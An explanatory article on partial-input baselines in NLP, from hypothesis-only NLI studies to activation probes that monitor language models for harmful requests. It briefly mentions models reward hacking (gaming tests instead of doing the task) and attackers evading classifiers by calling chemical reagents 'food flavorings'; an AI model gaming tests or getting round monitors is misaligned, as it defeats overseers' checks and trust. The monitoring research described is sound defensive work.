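# Partial-input baselines: from natural language inference to probes of harmful intent

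## The two tasks: natural language inference and probing for harm

A partial-input baseline is a classifier that receives only part of the input its task should require. If it still predicts the labels, a model can score well on that data without doing the task. The check became standard in natural language processing after 2018, when researchers showed that classifiers could predict how two sentences relate from only one of them. Researchers have since begun to apply it to activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal state. AI companies use these probes to detect dangerous requests and answers.

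### Natural language inference

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives a premise and a hypothesis and assigns one of three labels. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, *contradiction* that it is definitely not true, and *neutral* that it might be true.

For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which appeared in 2015, crowd workers received a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reprint the example from the workers' guidelines:

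| Role | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Premise | Two dogs are running through a field. |
| Hypothesis, entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Hypothesis, neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Hypothesis, contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors, so the entailed hypothesis must be true. The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but neither follows from the premise. Dogs running through a field are not sitting on a couch.

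The label depends on both sentences. The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is neutral after the premise "Two children are running through a field", since there may or may not be a dog nearby. The same hypothesis is a contradiction after "Two dogs are asleep on a kitchen floor", if both sentences describe the same photograph. A classifier that reads only the hypothesis lacks information the task requires, so one would expect it to do little better than guess.

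### Activation probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation or hidden state. This list depends on both the token and the text before it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, a token's activation at the final layer has 4,096 numbers.

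An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input, while the weights of the language model stay fixed. Most probes are linear and follow the formula

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h is the sum of each entry of h times the matching entry of w. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1, which is used as the estimated probability of harm. Suppose an activation had three entries instead of thousands, with h = (0.5, −1, 2), and training had produced w = (1.2, 0.4, 0.8) and b = −1. Then w·h is 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.6 = 1.8, adding b gives 0.8, and the sigmoid of 0.8 is about 0.69. The probe would flag this text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

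To train a probe, a developer collects labeled texts, runs each one through the language model, stores the activations from a chosen layer, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the harmful texts and low for the others. Nothing in the formula refers to harm, so training finds whatever direction in the activations best separates the two groups. If the harmful texts are also longer, blunter, or from a different source, that direction can partly reflect those differences.

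A text has many tokens but the monitor must produce one verdict, so the probe needs a rule for combining them. It can average the activations of all tokens or use only the last token's. Averaging works badly on long inputs, where a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues avoid this in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by scoring each token, keeping a running average of the scores that favors recent tokens, and taking the highest value that average reaches.

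Probes are attractive because they are cheap to run. A monitor has to detect worrying behavior and then trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026). A second language model can do the detecting, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a monitor about as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of running the service. A probe adds almost nothing to that cost because it uses activations the model has already computed while reading the prompt. Their team at Google DeepMind lets the probe decide the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a language model. This combination used the language model less than 10% of the time and still missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. Google has put probes for cyberattack misuse into the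 public versions of Gemini.

Anthropic built a similar cascade to block requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger stage. In a trial, the whole system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, beneath a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

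Some probes target the model's own conduct rather than the user's. The interpretability company Goodfire, for instance, trained probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model games a test instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that the probes caught cases missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning.

### Harmful request, harmful response, harmful user

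"Harmful" can describe several things in a conversation, and a probe learns whichever one its labels record. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks, "How can I get into my neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password?" Model A declines and offers to help if the user is locked out of their own network. Model B says "Sure!" and begins to list steps.

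| | Model A refuses | Model B answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt label | harmful | harmful |
| Response label | not harmful | harmful |

The prompt label records whether the user's request is harmful, and it is fixed before any model runs. The response label records whether the model's answer to a given prompt is harmful, so it can differ between models or between two answers from the same model.

The two labels often disagree in practice. Mishra and colleagues gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and collected 41,944 prompt-response pairs. About half the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful, and the two labels agreed on 50.46% of pairs. Part of the gap arises because two of the four source datasets define "malicious" as an attempt to override the model's instructions, which need not involve asking for anything dangerous. Whether a response is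 harmful also depends heavily on which model answers. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven.

An inference label describes the relation between a premise and a hypothesis. Whether a response label likewise describes the relation between a prompt and a response depends on the annotators' instructions. For *WildGuard*, a moderation dataset that labels prompt harm, response harm and refusal separately, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) showed annotators the whole exchange but told them to judge the response without regard to the query. If an annotator managed this, the response alone would determine the label. Mishra and colleagues instead asked a language model, as judge, whether the response complies with a malicious intent, which is hard to answer without the prompt. Anthropic's probe learns from labels that cover the entire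 exchange. The company had a practical reason to want the context, because attackers had persuaded models to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which made the answer look innocent to a classifier that read only the answer.

Some systems give only a single verdict of safe or unsafe. *CourtGuard* (2026) warns that reducing WildGuard's three labels to one verdict can lose information, for example when an answer opens with a refusal and then complies. In Anthropic's monitor, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude records after each response whether the request was potentially harmful and, separately, whether it refused.

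Neither the prompt label nor the response label identifies what the user intends to do. For example, a woman might type the Wi-Fi question word for word because her neighbor is on holiday and has asked her to restart the router. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to refusals, uses this ambiguity by giving the same request both a benign and a malicious backstory.

When datasets do label intent, the labels are guesses based on the text. For *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), annotators read each prompt on its own, wrote one sentence about the user's goal, and then labeled the prompt as safe or harmful. The researchers had chosen difficult prompts, and agreement about harm reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) also grades intent from the prompt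 alone, as benign, dual-use or malicious, and calls the grade "relatively subjective".

The word "intent" in a paper's title or method therefore doesn't reliably indicate what its probe has learned. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) finds a direction that separates harmful prompts from benign ones. *Safety Beyond the Interface* describes its goal as classifying "prompt intent" and trains on the same kind of label, so both probes detect the prompt label. If the woman with the router and a thief type the same sentence after the same text, the activations are identical and no probe can tell the two people apart.

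### Baselines and scores

A baseline is a simple method whose score is used for comparison with other methods. The simplest is the majority-class baseline, which ignores the input and always gives the most common label. On SNLI, where the three labels are about equally common, it gets 34.3% right. On the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, it would always answer "not harmful" and be right for about 96% of pairs, but it would miss every harmful response. Accuracy is close to useless on such imbalanced data, so work on probes mostly relies on two other scores, which depend only on how a classifier ranks the examples and need no threshold.

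AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose a probe scores ten responses, two of them harmful, and the harmful ones rank first and fourth. There are 2 × 8 = 16 ways to pair a harmful response with a harmless one. The first outranks all eight harmless responses and the fourth outranks six, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The initials stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic". The receiver operating characteristic is a curve that plots the share of harmful examples the probe flags against the share of harmless ones it flags, as the score threshold for flagging falls.

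AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the probe avoids flagging harmless examples along with the harmful ones. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful examples that the probe flags. A common way to compute the area is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each harmful example. In the example above, precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth place, so the AUPRC is 0.75. The chance level is the share of harmful examples, which is 0.2 here.

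The difference between AUROC and AUPRC shows when harm is rare. If there were ten times as many harmless responses, with the same spread of scores, the AUROC would stay at 0.875. But twenty harmless responses would now rank above the lower of the two harmful ones, so a monitor would have to flag 22 responses to catch both, with a precision of 2/22. The AUPRC would fall to about 0.55, against a chance level of 0.02. Mishra and colleagues give more weight to AUPRC for this reason. Readers also need to know the share of positives to interpret an AUPRC. On their test set, for example, an AUPRC of 0.05 is barely above the chance level of 0.036.

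A probe can also have a high AUROC and still be unusable in deployment. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a company that handles a million harmless exchanges a day gets 10,000 false alarms a day, and ordinary AUROC gives very little weight to false-positive rates this low. In their work on re-using representations, Cunningham and colleagues measure the area under the curve only between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

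All of these numbers measure how well a classifier ranks or sorts the examples, whichever part of the input it used, so a good score doesn't show that the classifier needed all of it. On SNLI, a classifier given only the hypotheses can predict a large share of the labels. Similarly, a probe that reads a whole exchange and predicts response labels well might rely only on the prompt, or on an opening "Sure!". *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examines whether probes for harmful requests read anything beyond the words of the prompt, and answers "only partly".

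## How hypothesis-only baselines exposed annotation artifacts

In 2018, three research groups independently trained classifiers on the hypotheses in SNLI without the premises. Each classifier got roughly twice as many labels right as the majority-class baseline, because of how crowd workers had written the hypotheses. Researchers have since found similar patterns in other kinds of data, including text written by language models.

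### The procedure

A partial-input baseline takes four steps:

1. Choose the part of the input to keep. For a hypothesis-only baseline, this is the hypothesis.
2. Cut every training example and every test example down to that part, and leave the labels unchanged.
3. Train a new model on the shortened training examples.
4. Test it on the shortened test examples, and compare its accuracy with the majority-class baseline and with a full-input model, which receives everything.

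The new model would receive only the second sentence of the pair "Two dogs are running through a field" and "The pets are sitting on a couch", along with the label *contradiction*.

The third step matters because a model trained on both sentences may do badly without one of them, even if the other contains enough information to predict the label. In *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, Tsuchiya (2018) trained a simple classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it scored 63.3%. A neural network trained on both sentences had never learned to work without a premise, and it scored only 48.6% on the same hypotheses when Tsuchiya replaced every word of the premises with an "unknown word" symbol.

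The new model can be a pretrained language model that is trained further on the shortened examples, as in many later baselines. It must learn the task from those examples only.

### SNLI and MultiNLI in 2018

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighboring words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI using only the hypotheses, against 34.3% for the majority-class baseline. They also tested it on MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with premises from more varied sources, such as fiction, letters and telephone calls. It scored 53.9% on genres that appeared in the training data and 52.3% on genres that didn't, against about 35% for the majority class. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

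This showed that the datasets contained cues, meaning features of the input that predict the label. It didn't show whether ordinary inference models, which read both sentences, were using them. To investigate, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. Examples that fastText had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone were "easy" and the rest were "hard". They then trained full-input models in the usual way and scored them on each part. One of the best models of the time, the Densely Interactive Inference Network, had these accuracies:

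| Test set | All examples | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as training | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The model got well over a third of the hard examples right, so it was using the premise to some extent. But its overall score overstated how well it could do inference when the hypothesis didn't help. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models relied heavily on the cues, although the easy examples might also be easier for a model that uses both sentences properly.

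Tsuchiya made the same kind of split and found more direct evidence. The neural network scored 90.1% on the easy examples and 65.6% on the hard ones. With the premises blanked out, it scored 56.7% on the easy examples and 34.7% on the hard ones, which is about chance. So the network had learned to predict some labels from hypotheses alone, even though it was always trained with the premises.

Stronger models soon narrowed the gap. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, on the hard SNLI examples that Gururangan and colleagues had released. It scored 82.7% on them and 91.7% on the full test set.

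### Where the cues come from

The SNLI workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label. Someone who does this hundreds of times is likely to settle on methods that work for almost any premise.

To write an entailment, a worker can replace a specific word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" or "beach" with "outdoors". For a neutral hypothesis, the worker can add a detail or purpose that the premise doesn't mention, which is why words such as "tall", "sad" and "because" are common there. For a contradiction, the worker can add a negation or write that the people are asleep, which rules out nearly any activity in a photograph. "Cat" is also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many original photographs show dogs.

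Gururangan and colleagues call the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. An artifact predicts the label but comes from the way people made the dataset, not from the task itself. A dataset can contain artifacts even if every example is correct. For instance, "a man is sleeping" does contradict "a man is running", but "sleeping" appears much more often in hypotheses labeled contradiction than in those with other labels.

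To find such words, the researchers used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Suppose a dataset has 30,000 hypotheses, with 10,000 for each label. "Nobody" appears in 300 of them, of which 280 are contradictions, 15 are neutral and 5 are entailments. Then:

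- p(nobody, contradiction) = 280/30,000, or about 0.0093.
- p(nobody) × p(contradiction) = 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.0033.
- The ratio is 2.8, and its natural logarithm is 1.03.

A PMI of zero means the word and the label are unrelated. Here "nobody" occurs with contradiction 2.8 times as often as by chance. The ratio for entailment is 0.05, which gives a PMI of about −3.

The plain formula gives too much weight to rare words. A word that appears three times in the dataset, always in contradictions, has a ratio of 3 and a PMI of 1.10. That is higher than the PMI of "nobody", though three occurrences could easily be a coincidence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before calculating. In the example, the counts for "nobody" become 380, 115 and 105, and its PMI falls to 0.64. The counts for the rare word become 103, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls to 0.02.

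In the real data, some words almost determined the label. Liu and colleagues found that 99.7% of the SNLI training hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions. But such words are rare. None of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction appeared in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions. The classifier's score came from many small cues, which would be hard to find by reading examples.

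Sentence length was another cue. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral, since adding a detail makes a sentence longer. About half of those with five or fewer tokens were entailments. Some workers seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailments, every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

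The workers' instructions probably contributed as well. Their example of an entailment, "There are animals outdoors", replaces "dogs" with "animals" and "field" with "outdoors", and drops the number of dogs. Both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI. The neutral example adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", as neutral hypotheses commonly do.

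Deleting the easy examples doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a cue that the label is not contradiction. A model may also lose the chance to learn something useful from the deleted examples, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing such patterns across the labels instead.

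### Ten datasets and how people built them

If the cues come from people writing sentences to fit labels, datasets made in other ways should have fewer of them. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested ten datasets in three groups. In *elicited* datasets, people wrote the hypotheses. In *judged* datasets, an automatic process supplied the sentence pairs and people only labeled them. In *recast* datasets, a program converted material from another language task into premises and hypotheses.

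They used the same neural network throughout, with only the hypothesis as input:

| Type | Dataset | Hypothesis only | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| Elicited | MultiNLI, same genres as training | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| Judged | SciTail | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| Judged | JOCI | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| Judged | ADD-1 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Judged | SICK | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Judged | MPE | 42.4% | 42.4% |
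| Recast | SPR | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| Recast | FN+ | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| Recast | DPR | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The hypothesis-only baseline beat the majority class on six of the ten datasets. It gained the most on SNLI and about 20 points on MultiNLI. On the judged datasets, it gained at most 6.5 points, and on three of them it had no gain. This fits the explanation that the cues come from people writing hypotheses, but the recast datasets show that cues can also arise when nobody writes one.

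FN+ tests whether a sentence keeps its meaning after a program replaces one word. A bad replacement often produces bad grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked samples of the hypothesis-only classifier's correct answers by hand and found that 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 20% of those that were not entailed. The classifier could apparently use grammar to predict the label.

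In SPR, by contrast, the hypotheses describe the participants in an event, for example whether they were aware of it or capable of feeling. A classifier can guess that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false, because experts are people and campaigns aren't. The hypothesis-only baseline beat the best published result on SPR, which was 80.6%, from a system that could use the premise. Poliak and colleagues treated this as a separate kind of bias because the classifier was using a pattern that would also hold outside the dataset.

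The result on DPR may reflect the classifier more than the data. Each hypothesis repeats the premise but replaces a pronoun with one of two possible nouns, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". A person could often judge whether the noun is right without seeing the premise. The 2018 network did no better than always guessing the majority class, but the whole dataset has only about 3,400 examples.

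Tsuchiya compared SNLI with SICK, one of the judged datasets. Both draw on captions from the same collection of photographs, and their sentences are similar in length and vocabulary. Tsuchiya used a Naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how common each word is under each label and picks the label that best fits the words in the sentence. It scored 63.3% on SNLI, but on SICK it labeled nearly every hypothesis neutral and scored 56.7%, the same as always choosing the majority class. Tsuchiya suggested that the difference might arise because people wrote SNLI's hypotheses, while rules generated the sentences in SICK. However, SICK has only 4,500 training pairs and SNLI has about 549,000, so the classifier also had far less data to learn any cues in SICK.

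### Stories, passages and images

Researchers had already run similar tests on other tasks. In the story cloze test, a system reads four sentences of a story and chooses the better of two endings. The designers had the same person write both endings for a story so that differences between writers couldn't reveal the answer, and nine simple baselines scored close to chance.

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, nevertheless reached 72.4% without the story, where chance was 50% and the best system at the time scored 2.3 points higher. Their linear classifier used the length of each ending and short sequences of words and characters. Wrong endings were slightly shorter, had fewer pronouns and used more negative words such as "hates". The same person had written both endings, so the cues came from the instruction to write a right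 or a wrong one. The designers' nine baselines had missed cues that this simple classifier found.

In reading comprehension, a system answers a question about a passage, so either part can be withheld. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested both versions in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* Many of their models had to select an answer from the passage, so for the question-only version they kept the candidate answers, put them in random places and filled the rest of the passage with random words. For the passage-only version, they gave each passage a random question.

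| Dataset and score | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs (accuracy) | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, missing prepositions (accuracy) | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Who-did-What (accuracy) | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN news articles (accuracy) | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1, overlap with the correct answer) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

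The Children's Book Test supplies 20 sentences from a story and asks for a word missing from the next sentence. For verbs and prepositions, the model did slightly better without the story, so these questions were a poor test of whether it could use the story. On bAbI, a set of 20 artificial reasoning tasks, models given no meaningful question scored above 50% on 14 of them.

Partial-input models did much worse on CNN and SQuAD. The CNN dataset replaces names with anonymous markers, so a model cannot use what it has learned about particular people. Kaushik and Lipton thought this might explain the low partial-input scores. SQuAD asks for a specific stretch of the passage, which is very hard to find if the passage is mostly random words.

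A partial-input baseline for questions about images can withhold the image. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reports that a model given only the question answered 17.15% correctly, compared with 19.43% for the best model that also had the image. People guessing without the image answered 7.86% correctly. The model had the advantage of training on the dataset, where it could learn which answers were common.

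*Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) gives an extreme example from another dataset, in which always answering "yes" to questions that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. To counter this, the researchers paired images so that the same question had a different answer for each. A model without the images cannot tell the two cases apart, so it must get at least one wrong. Gururangan and colleagues later recommended this kind of balancing for inference data.

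After 2018, more researchers checked their own datasets for cues before releasing them. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) found three dataset papers that reported partial-input baselines or similar checks in 2018 and seven in 2019. But nobody had published such a check for 36 of the 75 datasets in the survey.

### When language models write the hypotheses

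Developers now often use language models to write training and test data. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested whether this removes the artifacts that crowd workers introduce. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the original SNLI instructions, including the example about the two dogs, and had each model write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises.

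They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers based on BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. Accuracy was 72% on the human-written hypotheses, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama 2's and 96% on GPT-4's. Random guessing would score about 33%. The label was therefore easier to predict from the LLM-written hypotheses than from the crowd workers'.

Wrong labels don't explain the difference. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. GPT-4 followed the instructions well, but its sentences were repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total.

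The researchers also tested each classifier on hypotheses from the other sources. Each row in the table below is one classifier, and each column is the source of the test hypotheses:

| Trained on | SNLI | Llama 2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Every classifier scored well above chance on every source, so the humans and the models must have left some of the same cues. The classifier trained on human-written hypotheses scored higher on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on new human-written ones (72%). The classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses scored only 65% on human-written ones. Perhaps GPT-4 used some of the same methods as the crowd workers, but more consistently, and the workers also used methods that GPT-4 didn't.

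The shared instructions may be partly responsible. The word "outdoors", which appeared in their example of an entailment, was a strong sign of entailment in all three models' data. "Couch", from their example of a contradiction, was a sign of contradiction in Mistral's data. The models may also have encountered SNLI during training, but they didn't simply copy it, since their hypotheses shared few words with the SNLI hypotheses for the same premise and label.

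These hypothesis-only classifiers transferred to text from a different writer without being given any premises, so good transfer between datasets is weak evidence that a classifier has learned the task.

### Multiple choice without the question

Multiple-choice tests are a common way to measure what language models know. Here the partial-input baseline receives the answer options without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, followed much the same procedure as the 2018 studies, but started from Qwen3-4B, a small pretrained language model. They trained it to pick the right option and tested it on questions that it hadn't encountered in training:

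| Benchmark | Options only | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| HellaSwag | 87% | 25% |
| GoldenSwag | 93% | 25% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |

MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder version of MMLU. Its makers used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, raising the total from four to ten. More options should have made guessing harder, but the options-only score rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by a language model are easier to distinguish from right ones.

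GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag whose makers tried to remove questions that a model could answer from the options alone. They tested this only by prompting models, and a model trained on the options alone scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. Chandak and colleagues similarly found that training raised Qwen3-4B's options-only score on MMLU-Pro from 23% with prompting alone to 41%.

Prompting and training can reveal different weaknesses in a benchmark. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes training a model on the text of one part of a visual benchmark and testing it on the rest, always without images. Training raised the score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, whose template-generated questions contained patterns that a model could learn. It helped little on MMMU, which requires specialist knowledge. But GPT-4o, prompted without images, could already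 answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions, many of which were answerable from general knowledge. *MMGist* (2026) similarly reports text-only accuracy of 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams.

A capable model can also reconstruct the missing part of the input. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the options from three benchmarks. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then read a sample of the models' written reasoning, some of which relied on superficial cues. In one case, the model correctly picked "car engine" because the other three options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", the model got the question wrong.

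In other cases, the model guessed what the question was and then answered it. On ARC, the guess matched the real question 83% of the time when the model chose the right option, but only 9% of the time when it chose the wrong one. Written reasoning may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer, but these results suggest that some of the success came from knowledge the test was meant to measure. A word-counting classifier such as fastText could not have guessed the question, so the older scores were easier to interpret.

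For this reason, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, uses a stricter definition of a shortcut. It flags a question only if language models can answer it from the options alone and guess the missing question incorrectly. It flagged 21% of the questions in one of the 12 benchmarks audited.

Removing questions that a model can answer blind has limits too. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four answer options for each of 11,990 questions from Ukraine's official exams for judges. Haiku scored 38.3%, against 25% for chance. To check that it wasn't just favoring a certain position, such as option A, Ovcharov put the options in eight different orders. Haiku chose the right answer in all eight for 11.8% of the questions, or about 1,400. Random guessing would be expected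 to do so for fewer than one.

Ovcharov then removed the items that Haiku could answer without seeing the question, which left 8,128. Without the questions, Haiku scored 20.4% on these, slightly below chance, while GPT-5.6, a stronger model not used in the filtering, still scored 51.5%.

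## What a partial-input score proves and what it does not

A partial-input baseline that beats chance shows that the data contain a cue. It is tempting to go further and conclude that full-input models rely on the cue, or that they could not do the task without it. These are separate claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The data contain a cue. | A partial-input baseline beats chance on new examples. |
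| A full-input model uses the cue. | Its answers change when someone alters the cue but not the correct label. |
| The model can do the task when the cue fails. | It is right on examples where the cue points to the wrong label. |

A full-input model might correctly label "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction when the premise is about dogs running through a field. It may have compared the two sentences, or it may have learned that hypotheses containing "couch" are usually contradictions. A hypothesis-only baseline is a different model trained on different inputs, so its score can't show which of these the full-input model did. A better test would change the premise to "A dog and a cat are sitting on a couch". The correct label is then entailment, while the hypothesis and any cue in it stay the same.

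### Cues that a partial-input baseline misses

A low score means that one classifier found no useful pattern in one part of the input, but the full input may still contain a trivial one. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built two modified versions of SNLI to show this.

In the simpler version, they made three copies of each example, one for each possible label, and replaced the premise in each copy with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only baseline cannot beat chance because it receives the same sentence with three different labels. A full-input model can get everything right by copying the premise, which a premise-only baseline would reveal.

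The other version defeats both baselines. Feng and colleagues added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F). The combination determines the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

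Suppose a classifier is given only the hypothesis's code word, B. The premise may contain A, C or E, so all three labels are equally likely. The premise's code word alone is just as uninformative, because every row of the table also contains each label once. The two code words together determine the label.

The SNLI sentences around the code words still carry their own cues, so a hypothesis-only baseline would beat chance on this version without using the code words. To remove those cues, the researchers describe a dataset of only the nine pairs. Each half alone gives 33.3% accuracy and both together give 100%, although there are no sentences to reason about. Even with both halves, a linear classifier that gives each code word its own weight for each label and adds the weights up cannot get all nine pairs right.

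Feng and colleagues then looked for a cue of this kind in the real SNLI data. They trained classifiers based on BERT on three versions of the input:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | 70.1% |
| Hypothesis and the last noun of the premise | 74.6% |
| Hypothesis and the whole premise | 88.3% |

The hypothesis-only model got 29.9% of the examples wrong. Adding one noun raised accuracy by 4.5 points, equivalent to 15% of those errors. In one example, the premise describes a boy smiling at a camera and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The hypothesis-only model predicted entailment, but with "camera" added, the model correctly predicted contradiction. The training examples closest to this one in the model's representation also paired a camera in the premise with a crying child in the hypothesis.

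The researchers count this as an artifact because "camera" alone gives a person no good reason to reject the hypothesis. One could object that the word gives real information about the premise, since children in front of cameras often smile. Either way, the model gained accuracy without receiving the rest of the premise. Some of the remaining 13.7 points may come from similar patterns, so the gap between a partial-input and a full-input score doesn't measure how much inference the full-input model does.

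Word overlap is a more familiar cue that requires both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched the MultiNLI training data for hypotheses made up entirely of words from the premise. They found 2,158 labeled entailment and 261 labeled otherwise. A model that always predicts entailment for such pairs will usually be right, but it will also wrongly predict that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor."

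McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate thousands of test pairs, and half of the pairs had high word overlap but no entailment. All four models they tested had scored well on MultiNLI, but their accuracy on the pairs without entailment was mostly below 10%, where chance was 50%. BERT got 0% right when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. A hypothesis-only baseline cannot measure overlap, so no score it got could have revealed this failure.

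Despite such results, some dataset papers still treat a low score as proof of quality. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two versions of Google's Gemma model scored between 21% and 29% when given only the hypotheses. Since random guessing would give 33.3%, the paper concludes that the dataset requires reasoning over both sentences. However, these are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and a model that always answered "neutral" because the premise was missing would average only 16.7% across three equally common labels. The low scores may therefore reflect how the models respond to a missing premise. If the researchers only prompted the models, without training them on the hypotheses, the models also could not have learned the dataset's cues.

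Removing the examples that a hypothesis-only model can solve doesn't remove word overlap either. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) took just under 300 hypotheses from each of the "easy" and "hard" parts of SNLI and predicted their labels with BLEU, a score that counts the word sequences two texts share. This crude method did better on the hard examples than on the easy ones.

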